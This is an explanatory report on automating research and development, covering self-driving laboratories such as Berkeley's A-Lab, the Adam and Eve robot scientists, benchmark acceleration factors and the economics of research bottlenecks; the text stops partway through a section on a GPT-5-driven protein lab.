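# Automating research and development from end to end, and what it would mean for economic growth

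## Research as a chain of tasks, and what automating it means

Research and development (R&D) is the work of discovering something new and turning it into a product or process people can use. Machines have long done parts of this work. Telescopes extend human sight, computers fit statistical models faster than people can, and drug companies use robots to screen millions of compounds. The newer aim is to connect these steps, so that software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result goes back to the software without human involvement. Artificial intelligence (AI) that reads papers, writes code and proposes hypotheses has widened the range of steps such a system could cover.

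How far research can be automated matters to economists because long-run growth in living standards depends on new ideas, and until recently only people could produce them. If machines could do so alone, the amount of research would no longer depend on the number of researchers. Some economists expect growth to explode in that case. Others expect it to rise slowly, because the steps that are hard to automate would hold back the rest.

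Research can be treated as a chain of tasks that runs from a question through hypothesis, design, physical experiment, analysis and revision to scale-up and approval, after which people can use the product. Full automation means that machines do every step, while partial automation leaves at least one to people.

### A battery material, step by step

A new battery material makes a good example because its chain mixes thinking, physical work and plain waiting.

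| Step | In a battery project | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Decide that a better solid electrolyte is worth looking for | Thinking |
| Hypothesis | Guess which family of compounds will let lithium ions through | Thinking |
| Design | Choose a recipe and a firing temperature | Thinking |
| Physical experiment | Weigh, mix, fire, grind and measure; build test cells and run them | Physical work, then waiting |
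| Analysis | Work out which crystal formed and how well it conducts | Thinking |
| Revision | Change the recipe and go round again | Thinking |
| Scale-up | Find a factory process and build the plant | All three |
| Approval | Test thousands of cells to a customer's standard | Physical work and waiting |

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine in Berkeley that covers the middle of this chain. The team was looking for solid electrolytes, the material that carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes, among chlorides that moisture in the air can ruin, so the robots work inside a sealed glovebox full of nitrogen. For each sample, the robots take about 19 minutes to dispense the powders and 20 minutes to mix them. Firing takes 21 hours on average, and the robots then take about 37 minutes to grind the product and prepare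 it for X-ray measurement.

Robot arms twice as fast would not have shortened the 21-hour furnace cycle, but two furnaces, each with room for six samples, allowed several to be heated at once. Running full and without a pause, the furnaces could fire about 14 samples a day, but samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating profile. The campaign processed 352 samples in 53 days, or between six and seven a day.

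People still did some of the work. They sealed each X-ray sample by hand under plastic film before it went to an instrument outside the glovebox, and the conductivity measurement was only partly automatic. Fei and colleagues think a fully automatic line is technically feasible but decided against one because of cost, robustness and flexibility. People also chose the goal and the family of compounds, and they designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones. Software agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model, proposed the other 263.

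One of the agents looked for odd results and suggested an explanation and an experiment to test it. For example, a manganese-scandium compound had conducted poorly after firing at 450 °C. The software attributed this to an incomplete reaction and raised the temperature in stages to 550 °C, and a close relative of the compound then conducted about three times as well. The team counted a sample as a success if it conducted reasonably and had nearly the right crystal structure throughout. None of the initial human-designed samples passed. One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed did (1.33%), as did four of the last 75 (5.33%). The success rate rose, but so few successes are weak evidence of a trend.

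The next step from a conducting powder towards a battery is to build small cells and charge and discharge them many times. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ALBATROSS*, built a robot that mixes a liquid electrolyte, assembles a coin-sized cell and starts its test in about four minutes. The test then runs for about six days. A full batch of 48 cells takes some 200 minutes to build, so an infinitely fast robot would shorten the whole cycle by about 2%. Lee and colleagues also identify the long evaluation of the cell, rather than assembly, as the main obstacle. More test channels would give more results per month, but each result would still take about six days. A loop that needs one result to choose the next experiment would therefore run no faster.

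Testing a battery over its whole working life can take even longer, sometimes years. If past data resemble the new design closely enough, prediction can replace much of the waiting, though with some error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public records of small cylindrical cells and applied it to 123 large cells of the kind used in electric cars. The model used only the first 50 charging cycles of about half the cells, and its predictions of average cycle life were off by 7.2%. They estimate that the evaluation would take 33 days, compared with 1,333 for the conventional method.

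Laboratory researchers rarely see the steps that come next. Frith, Lacey and Ulissi (2023), in *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*, estimate that an early laboratory project costs at least $10,000 to $100,000, while reaching series production costs roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. A carmaker first wants prototype cells (A-samples), then cells with a frozen design (B-samples), then cells from series production (C-samples), and finally cells made at full scale. Testing grows from hundreds of cells at the first stage to tens of thousands at the third, and fewer than ten cells in a million are allowed to be defective. Building the plant also takes years.

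It typically takes 10 to 20 years to turn a laboratory discovery into a commercial product, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). The materials scientist Ann Mari Svensson told SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, that the first lithium-ion batteries, which went on sale in 1991, followed 20 to 25 years of intensive research.

*Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when only the first steps of such a chain get faster. It reports that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. Some materials need equipment that no factory has. Others are prohibitively expensive to make by the tonne, though cheap by the milligram, or would use up a large part of the world's supply of some element. Lithium-sulfur batteries promised, in theory, five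 to ten times the capacity of lithium-ion. Researchers mostly measured that capacity in coin cells over 50 to 200 charging cycles and overlooked problems such as a loss of capacity that speeds up after the first hundred. Once binders, current collectors and the other parts of a working battery were included, the gain was about twofold. If discovery takes three of the fifteen years needed to bring a product to market, making discovery a hundred times faster still leaves a wait of about twelve years.

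Spurgeon and colleagues want automated laboratories to account for cost, durability and manufacturing limits from the first experiment, so that fewer candidates fail late. This would avoid some wasted rounds of experiments, but the plant would still need to be built.

### Tools, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists

People call very different research systems "autonomous", and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes four kinds. An AI assistant does one activity, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under a person's close direction. An agentic system combines many computer tasks, up to writing a finished paper, and need not act on the physical world. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. King reserves "AI Scientist" for a system that also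 forms explicit hypotheses, chooses experiments that could distinguish between rival hypotheses, and revises its account of the world afterwards. A self-driving laboratory need not do any of this, so it may find the best recipe without explaining why it works.

To describe how much people still do, King proposes six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
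| 0: No scientific autonomy | Runs calculations and searches on request | Everything else, from question to conclusion |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task | Set the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve, and carry information between steps |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Fix the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
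| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses in a broad field and reports conclusions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery itself |

The Berkeley glovebox is at about level 3, though the steps where a person seals a sample or loads a cell are still at level 2.

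King insists that a higher level does not mean better science, because autonomy measures only how much people intervene. Capability, reliability, breadth and the importance of the results all need separate reporting. Important discoveries can come from a machine at level 3, and one at level 5 can still get things wrong or find nothing that matters. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, ranks very low on autonomy because it picks no questions and runs no experiments, yet biologists can now look up its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

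The levels also cover only the discovery of knowledge, while a research chain ends in a product. A level 5 system could discover an excellent electrolyte and leave the factory and the carmaker's approval tests entirely to people, which would still be partial automation by the definition above. King argues that machines can already do the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integration. This may well be right for the reasoning steps, but it fits the furnace and the six-day test less well, because there is nothing there to integrate.

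### Adam and Eve

King has a stake in these definitions because he led the project at Aberystwyth University in Wales that built the two machines to which he traces the field's origins.

Adam started work at the end of 2005, searching for the genes that encode "locally orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists know that yeast has these enzymes but not which genes encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. For each orphan enzyme, the software looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. The software then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain that lacked the gene. Robots grew such strains with and without the nutrient, alongside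 normal yeast for comparison, and statistical software judged whether the growth curves supported the hypothesis. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 of these experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days.

The experiments supported 12 of the 20 hypotheses that the software produced about 13 enzymes. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper that announced the results, reports that manual experiments confirmed Adam's conclusions. According to the later, more exact account, people checked three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the existing literature.

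One of the 20 went wrong because Adam's model of yeast was incomplete. Adam's experiments appeared to show that a gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, though there is some evidence that the gene does both jobs. The model contained no regulation of that kind, so the software could not take this explanation into account. People had supplied the model, along with the question, the collection of yeast strains and the corrections to the database. Sparkes and colleagues also acknowledged that Adam was not yet cost-effective compared with human scientists.

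Eve, which followed in 2009, searched for drugs. A conventional screen tests every compound in a library, one after another. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, had Eve screen 4,800 compounds that way and fit a model relating chemical structure to effect. The model then picked 96 more compounds from the unused part of the library, the results went back into the model, and the loop ran three times. People framed the problem, engineered the yeast-based tests, kept the machine supplied, and started some of the programs by hand between stages.

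Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound that others had investigated as a cancer treatment, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. Eve found this using its ordinary screening and confirmation modes, without the learning loop. The case for the loop rests on a simulation in which Williams and colleagues replayed recorded results for all 14,400 compounds in the library. In the example they show, testing between a third and a half of the compounds and skipping the rest gave the best return.

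In King's telling, today's self-driving laboratories descend from Eve's closed-loop search, and AI scientists from Adam's hypothesis testing.

### From tasks to the growth of ideas

Economists compress the whole chain into an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the researchers, machines and existing knowledge that go into research. Paul Romer's version of 1990, which Goldschlag and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group restate for general readers, sets the growth rate equal to the number of researchers times their efficiency. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, replaces the head count with a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. In terms of growth rates, his equation reads:

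Ż/Z = ζ · Z⁻ᵝ · R

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as the productivity of a factory or the life expectancy of heart patients, and Ż/Z is its growth rate. R is the combined output of all the research tasks, and ζ is a constant. The research difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast research gets harder as Z advances, so when β is above zero, the same effort yields ever smaller percentage gains. (Jones uses φ, where β = 1 − φ.) When β is zero and R is a simple count of researchers, the equation reduces to Romer's.

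Partial automation has its effect only through R, which depends on how the tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is below 1, the scarce task limits R, but if σ is above 1, the plentiful task can replace the scarce one.

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, designing materials and testing them, each with an output of 1. Machines then make design more and more productive, while the output of testing stays at 1. When σ = 1/2, R is the harmonic mean of the two outputs, which is two divided by the sum of their reciprocals. When σ = 1, R is their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

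| Output of design | R at σ = 1/2 | R at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite |

The middle column has a ceiling of 2 for the same reason that covering the first of two equal legs of a journey instantly would only double the average speed. If the people who used to design now help with testing and double its output as well, the ceiling rises to 4. The right-hand column has no ceiling. Slow testing still holds back progress there, but enough extra design can always make up for it.

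A bottleneck is a task that limits total output however productive the other tasks become. Testing is a bottleneck at σ = 1/2 but not at σ = 1. Jones assumes that σ is below 1, so his model always has bottlenecks, and the open question is how tightly they limit output. The battery chain makes this assumption plausible, since no number of clever recipes can substitute for testing a cell. The predictions of battery life by Zhang and colleagues are some evidence against it, because a thinking task replaced much of a waiting task.

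### Why the last steps matter for growth

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, which is not true of ordinary goods. Every battery factory in the world can follow the same recipe, whereas a given kilogram of lithium can go into only one factory's cells. One discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and an economy that produces ideas faster can grow faster.

The supply of researchers has limited how fast new ideas are found. A researcher takes decades to raise and train, and no country can increase the share of its population in research forever. Goldschlag and Ozimek note that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth stayed weak. Some economists attribute this pattern to ideas getting harder to find, and others to problems elsewhere in the economy. Machines are not limited in the same way. A company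 can build more of them in months, and if they do research, some of their discoveries will make the next machines cheaper or better. In some economic models, this feedback allows growth to explode.

However, the feedback loop closes only if machines can do every step. If people still have to do one, the number of people able to do it matters again, and σ determines how much. To tell whether replacing 90% of research tasks is nearly as good as replacing all of them, we need evidence of both how many steps machines can do and how much the remaining steps slow the rest.

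## Benchmark experiments on self-driving laboratories

A benchmark experiment gives two methods the same search problem and compares how quickly each finds a good answer. For a self-driving laboratory, one method is the software that normally chooses its experiments, and the other is usually something simple, such as choosing at random. These comparisons measure how much the software speeds up the loop in the middle of the research chain, where design, physical experiment, analysis and revision repeat many times.

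### How the software chooses the next experiment

Nearly all the self-driving laboratories reviewed in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use Bayesian optimisation. The software keeps a statistical model that predicts the result of every untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are less certain for recipes far from those already tested. A scoring rule combines the prediction and the uncertainty, and the machine runs the recipe with the highest score. The software then updates the model with the result and scores the remaining recipes again.

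Suppose a laboratory wants an electrolyte that conducts well. Its best sample so far scores 5.0, and it has four recipes left to test. (The numbers are invented.)

| Recipe | Predicted result | Uncertainty | Sum of the two | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.22 |
| B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.42 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.01 |

The simplest rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the largest sum, which here is B. Another popular rule uses the expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which a recipe would beat the current best if every failure counted as zero. For a prediction m with uncertainty s and a current best b, it is

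EI = (m − b) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Recipe A has an 84% chance of beating 5.0, but would beat it by only 0.26 on average when it did. B has a 39% chance and would win by about 1.06. Both rules therefore choose B, although its predicted result is below the current best.

The machine makes B and measures 3.1, which is lower than the model predicted. The model treats B and D as similar, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results, so it lowers its prediction for D from 3.0 to 2.4 and narrows the uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.8. Its predictions for A and C stay the same because they resemble B too little. Recipe A now has the highest score, so the machine makes it next. The experiment with B did not improve the best result, but it showed that this part of the search space is less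 promising than the model had predicted.

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real chemical reaction. A language model set up and supervised the search, while an ordinary optimisation program chose the routine experiments. The yield rose from 30% to 59% in five days and 23 experiments.

### Two ways to measure the gain

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments that a reference method needs to reach some target, divided by the number that the self-driving laboratory needs. The enhancement factor instead fixes the number of experiments and compares the best results. In the notation of Adesiji and colleagues, slightly simplified:

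AF = n_ref / n_SDL

EF(n) = y_SDL(n) / y_ref(n)

Here n_ref and n_SDL are the numbers of experiments needed to reach the same target, and y(n) is the best result after n experiments. If random search needs 60 experiments to find a good catalyst and the software needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If, after 10 experiments each, the software's best catalyst is 1.5 times as active as the best from random search, the enhancement factor is 1.5.

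Both numbers depend on the problem as well as on the software. Random search needs 69 experiments to have an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1% (because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 1/2), and 693 for the top 0.1%. Software that reached the easier target in 12 experiments and the harder one in 30 would have an acceleration factor of about 6 or about 23, depending on which target its developers reported. If the best possible recipe is only 20% better than the median one, no method can have an enhancement factor above 1.2 against random search.

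### What the benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 publications on self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% tried to benchmark performance. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They list 33 of these factors individually, which are grouped below by kind of evidence.

| What the two methods searched | Factors | Range | Median |
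|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 to 56 | 18 |
| Records of past experiments | 19 | 1.3 to 100 | 5 |
| A computer model | 7 | 1.3 to 25 | 7.4 |
| All | 33 | 1.3 to 100 | 6 |

Most of the evidence comes from replays, in which the software looks up a recorded result instead of running an experiment. Replays cost little, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of times, which reduces the effect of luck. The record 100-fold reduction in experiments comes from a replay of recorded data about palladium films, in which the software needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

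Physical experiments should be the best evidence, and their median is three times as high. But there are only seven of them, and some look less impressive on closer examination. Two come from a single search for the toughest design among a family of 3D-printed structures. The reference method tested a grid of 600 designs, three times each. The software was 18 times faster at reaching the performance of the best design on the grid, and 56 times faster if the target was the best performance the software reached within a time budget. The enhancement factor in the same study was 1.2, so the software could fairly be described as either 56 times faster or 20% better.

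Another of the seven, a nine-variable search for light-emitting nanocrystals, has a factor of 37.5. The laboratory first made 150 samples spread evenly over the search space, and the best of them emitted 151 photons for every 100 it absorbed. The software then reached 158 after four further rounds, and 150 divided by 4 is 37.5. However, the software had learned from those 150 samples. If they count as part of its search, it needed 154 experiments and the factor falls just below 1. Counting them this way may be too harsh, since the evenly spread samples never reached 158, but the result is only weak evidence that the software could have saved 146 experiments.

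The gain tends to rise with the number of variables. Adesiji and colleagues' explanation is that each added variable multiplies the possible recipes, which slows random search more than a method that learns. In their list, the median factor is 2.5 for searches with up to three variables, 8 for those with four or five, and also 8 for those with six or more, so the evidence for a rise beyond five variables is thin. The choice of algorithm matters about as much. Liang, Gongora and colleagues (2021) replayed the data on printed structures in *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains* and found factors of 2, 4 and 8 for three versions of Bayesian optimization. A newer program, *Bgolearn* (2026), needed 22 steps on an artificial test problem with five variables, while random search needed 72, a factor of 3.3.

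The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a recipe with four variables. After that, random search catches up, because the order of experiments hardly matters once a laboratory has tested most of the space. When studies compare the property itself, such as strength or yield, the factor lies between 1 and 2. Some studies count good recipes instead, and their highest factor is 23.

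Chemists do not choose their experiments at random, so a factor of 6 over random search need not mean a factor of 6 over a chemist. Only two of the 33 factors involve a person's choices, and both are 1.3. In one, the software needed 10 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while experts needed 13 or 14. The other compares people with random search, so it does not test the software. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger contest between 50 expert chemists and the software, using recorded data for a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

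Language models might supply the knowledge that gave the chemists their head start. Möller and colleagues cite a search for a catalyst with 25 variables, in which a team of experts spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about 160 experiments and a language model took about one hour. The model ran its experiments twice as fast, but it kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts found the more active catalyst. In another study they cite, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results before giving them to language-model agents, and the agents did about as well as before. The agents had apparently relied on what they learned in training and made little use of the experimental results, which Bayesian optimisation uses well.

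These results are evidence about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work. An acceleration factor of 6 means that better choices of experiment replaced five of every six experiments that the reference method needed. Thinking can therefore replace much of the physical testing, at least against a weak reference method, but not all of it, because the software learns only from the experiments that are still run.

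### From fewer experiments to less time

Besides needing fewer experiments, a self-driving laboratory can save time by doing each one faster and by running at night and at weekends. If nothing else changes, the three gains multiply. Suppose a team needs 60 experiments of four hours each and works 40 hours a week, so the search takes six weeks. A self-driving laboratory needs 10 experiments, does each in two hours and runs for 160 hours a week. It finishes in 21 hours, a speedup of 6 × 2 × 4 = 48.

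Running around the clock adds less where ordinary laboratories already leave their equipment on overnight. The 21-hour furnace cycle in Berkeley, for example, would take just as long if a person loaded the furnace. Faster experiments can also be less precise. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, simulated searches with different amounts of measurement noise and found that noise made the software worse at finding good recipes. They warn that running experiments faster often cannot compensate.

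Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, measured how much each of several improvements sped up a search run entirely on computers. The task was to find a catalyst by simulating how molecules stick to metal surfaces. Software prepared some of the input files a thousand times faster than a researcher, but this barely shortened the project, because each of these jobs had taken the researcher only about ten minutes. Much more time went into running the simulations and waiting for someone to notice that one had stopped. Better starting guesses and automatic restarts cut this time from 72 hours per simulated configuration to 20, a factor of 3.6. Using a learning algorithm to choose candidates cut the number that had to be simulated to a third. Together, these changes speed up the search about 10 times, or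 15 to 20 times if a trained model also replaces many of the simulations.

The thousandfold gain saved researchers some dull work. Kavalsky and colleagues therefore separate how long a project takes from how much time researchers spend working on it. A machine may greatly reduce one while barely changing the other.

Volk and Abolhasani ask for similar care in reporting what machines in physical laboratories have done. One of their own reactors could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one of its ingredients went bad within two days, so someone had to make a fresh supply every other day. They would report this as a month of assisted and two days of unassisted operation. The same reactor could in principle take 1,200 measurements an hour, but the rate was about 100 an hour for the slower reactions they studied.

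Faults also interrupt overnight runs. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, point out that current designs often assume nearly perfect automation, with robot arms that follow fixed movements between fixed positions. A missing vial holder, a dropped vial or a lost connection between instruments can then stop everything. To deal with such faults, they let a person steer the arm remotely with a joystick-like mouse and a camera. This saves a trip to the laboratory, but somebody still has to be awake. In the example above, a fault on Friday evening that nobody fixed until Monday morning would add about 60 hours to a 21-hour search.

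### Which work to count

The speedup of 48 excludes the work of setting up the search. Möller and colleagues note that specialists normally have to connect the optimiser to the instruments, write the program and keep it running. Suppose this takes three weeks, and the laboratory can then reuse the set-up for further searches.

| Searches with one set-up | By hand | Self-driving, with set-up | Speedup |
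|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 1.9 |
| 10 | 60 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 14 |
| 100 | 600 weeks | 15.5 weeks | 39 |

The speedup approaches 48 only if the laboratory repeats nearly the same kind of search many times. Adesiji and colleagues report that benchmarks often leave out the experiments used to develop the laboratory and set the bounds of the search, though these may take substantial work. In a related field, the design of mechanical parts by computer, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) recommends that anyone who spreads set-up work over many uses report the number of uses.

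*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an acceleration factor is meaningful only if researchers define its numerator, its denominator and the work that counts. Otherwise a laboratory can raise its ratio by using more instruments at once, choosing an easier test or leaving out human labour, even while it confirms fewer findings with the same resources. The paper calls for both methods being compared to have the same instrument hours, materials, samples, human hours, calendar time and capacity for parallel work. The total should include set-up, cleaning, calibration, analysis, repairs and every failed attempt.

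A comparison of raw throughput shows how misleading such a ratio can be. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a chemist rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day by hand, while one automated system can make up to 6,048 thin films. The ratio is about 600, but making a film and running a reaction are different tasks. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rule out direct ratios between unequal workloads and ask laboratories to report batch times, parallel devices, retries and manual interventions. Möller and colleagues' reaction search ran fewer than five experiments a day, no more than a chemist might do, but it cost less and used less starting material than a search directed by people.

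Even an honest total does not tell us whether the gain came from better choices or from faster machines. Xu and colleagues propose testing all four combinations of the two. With the earlier example, the results might look like this:

| | Experiments by hand | Experiments by robot |
|---|---|---|
| People choose | 42 days | 5.3 days |
| Software chooses | 7 days | 1.8 days |

Here the robot works in batches, so the software must choose several experiments before it sees any results, and it needs 20 experiments instead of 10. As a result, the software makes the search only three times faster with the robot, compared with six times faster when experiments are done by hand. Together, the robot and software make the search 24 times faster, which is half the product of their separate speedups.

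There is no agreed standard yet for benchmarking self-driving laboratories. The priorities at *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), a workshop with more than 50 participants, included clearer benchmarks that demonstrate the value of these laboratories. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes measuring the information gained per unit of cost, which would give credit to an informative failure such as recipe B.

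### What a faster search leaves to people

In all these benchmarks, people chose the goal and the recipes that the software could consider. In a replay, the best answer is already in the records, while a physical search is limited by the list of ingredients. Möller and colleagues used their system to search for a liquid mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees, give or take one. The system found and corrected a faulty measurement during the search, but got no closer than 67.8 degrees. It correctly concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the available ingredients and recommended changing the formulation. An acceleration factor would not reflect this useful result, because the search never reached its target.

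People also do physical work before and after the automated loop. Xu and colleagues give the example of RoboChem, a machine that optimises light-driven reactions. Researchers define its search space, prepare its stock solutions and isolate the products.

The winning recipe then needs another test. When a search compares many noisy measurements, the highest is probably partly due to luck, so Xu and colleagues want new samples and, where possible, a different kind of measurement before anyone calls the result a discovery. Chemists' objections to the compounds reported by Berkeley's A-Lab were about this kind of confirmation. The measured property may also be only a proxy for the one that matters. After one robotic search for a conductive battery electrolyte, researchers still had to test the candidates in pouch cells, which were themselves an early step towards a battery that a carmaker could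 buy.

The gain to research as a whole from a faster search depends on these later steps. Suppose discovery and everything after it are two equally important tasks, like design and testing in the earlier example. Speeding up only discovery, by the median factor of 6, would then raise total research output from 1 to 1.7 if σ is 1/2, and to 2.4 if σ is 1.

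## Case reports from automated laboratories

Benchmarks measure how quickly software searches but leave out much of the surrounding work. A case report describes what one laboratory did on one problem, including, if its builders are candid, which jobs people did and which experiments failed. Because the laboratory can rarely be compared with anything, a case report is poor evidence of speed, but it is better evidence of which steps machines can do.

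### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a well-documented and much-disputed case. Some of its builders later worked on the sealed glovebox described earlier, but the original line handled powders in open air. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes using A-Lab to try to make compounds that the team believed at the time nobody had made.

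People set the task. They filtered a database of computed crystals for compounds that should be stable, and excluded any that contained rare, toxic or radioactive elements or were listed in two collections of known materials. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team picked those whose starting powders were easy to get.

Software then proposed up to five recipes per target. One model, trained on 33,343 published procedures, identified the most similar known materials and selected ingredients based on theirs, and another predicted the firing temperature. Robots carried out the recipes. A dispenser weighed the powders into a vial, and a centrifuge mixed them with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls for nine minutes. A pipette moved the slurry into a crucible to dry. A robot arm then loaded up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces, which held the firing temperature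 for four hours. After the crucibles cooled, a shaker ground the product to powder, and another arm poured it through a mesh onto a holder, flattened it and slid it into an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are spaced, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. A neural network estimated which compounds were in the powder, and a second program checked the estimate by fitting a calculated pattern to the measured one (Rietveld refinement). If the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab went on to the next target. Otherwise, a learning algorithm identified the intermediate compounds that had formed and looked for ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first route used up nearly all the available energy before the last reaction. A route through a different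 intermediate left about ten times as much energy for that reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. According to the 2023 paper, the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets.

The learning loop contributed less than the word "autonomous" might suggest. In the corrected figures, 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes borrowed from the literature, and only six needed the loop. The lab failed to make 17 targets. Eleven failed because the reactions were too slow, one because an ingredient evaporated, and one because the material melted into a glass. Three failures were probably due to errors in the computed database, and calculations had already marked the last target as slightly unstable. People made two of the slow-reacting targets by regrinding the powder and firing it at a higher temperature. Any solid-state chemist would try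 this, but the algorithm did not have it as an option.

### What the correction changed

Outside researchers raised two objections, one about whether A-Lab had really made the compounds and the other about whether the compounds were new.

A compound can be hard to identify from its X-ray pattern because more than one compound can fit the same pattern, particularly when the powder is a mixture. The database also assumes that every element has its own place in the crystal, whereas in real oxides two similar metals often share places at random. The team counted such a disordered version of a target as a success, but it may be a material that chemists already know. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The two collections used for filtering did not include those reports.

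Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, responded in early 2026 after refitting the patterns by hand, with outside reviewers assessing the new analysis.

| | 2023 paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Meaning of "new" | New compounds | New to the prediction software |

One compound was excluded because it was in the training data by mistake. In the four inconclusive cases, X-rays alone were not enough to distinguish the target from other known compounds.

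The success rate fell only modestly, but the last row of the table limits what can be concluded from the experiment. Making a compound without having seen its recipe is a real achievement, and A-Lab showed that robots can keep up this kind of powder chemistry for weeks, but not that they can discover materials. Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They also distinguish A-Lab's record from Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism of GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals. That criticism concerned the predictions, not A-Lab's syntheses.

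A-Lab ran its experiments in 17 days, and settling what they had produced took about two years. Most of that was surely not working time, but people still had to examine the diffraction patterns one by one to reach a conclusion.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 A-Lab was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At the lab's 2023 pace of 21 recipes a day, that would mean a person finishes about one recipe every five days. This is believable for someone who makes one sample at a time, but a chemist can put eight crucibles in a furnace at once. People still choose the direction of the research and maintain the machines. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at night, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

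### GPT-5 and the protein mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, gave GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, a much larger robotic laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the model to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, the contents of broken-up bacteria (the lysate) make a protein from a piece of DNA in a test tube. The mixture also needs salts, sugars, amino acids and an energy supply, and these interact in ways that are hard to predict.

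GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A checking program rejected any plate that the robots could not make. The robots then dispensed the liquids, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. The results went back to the model.

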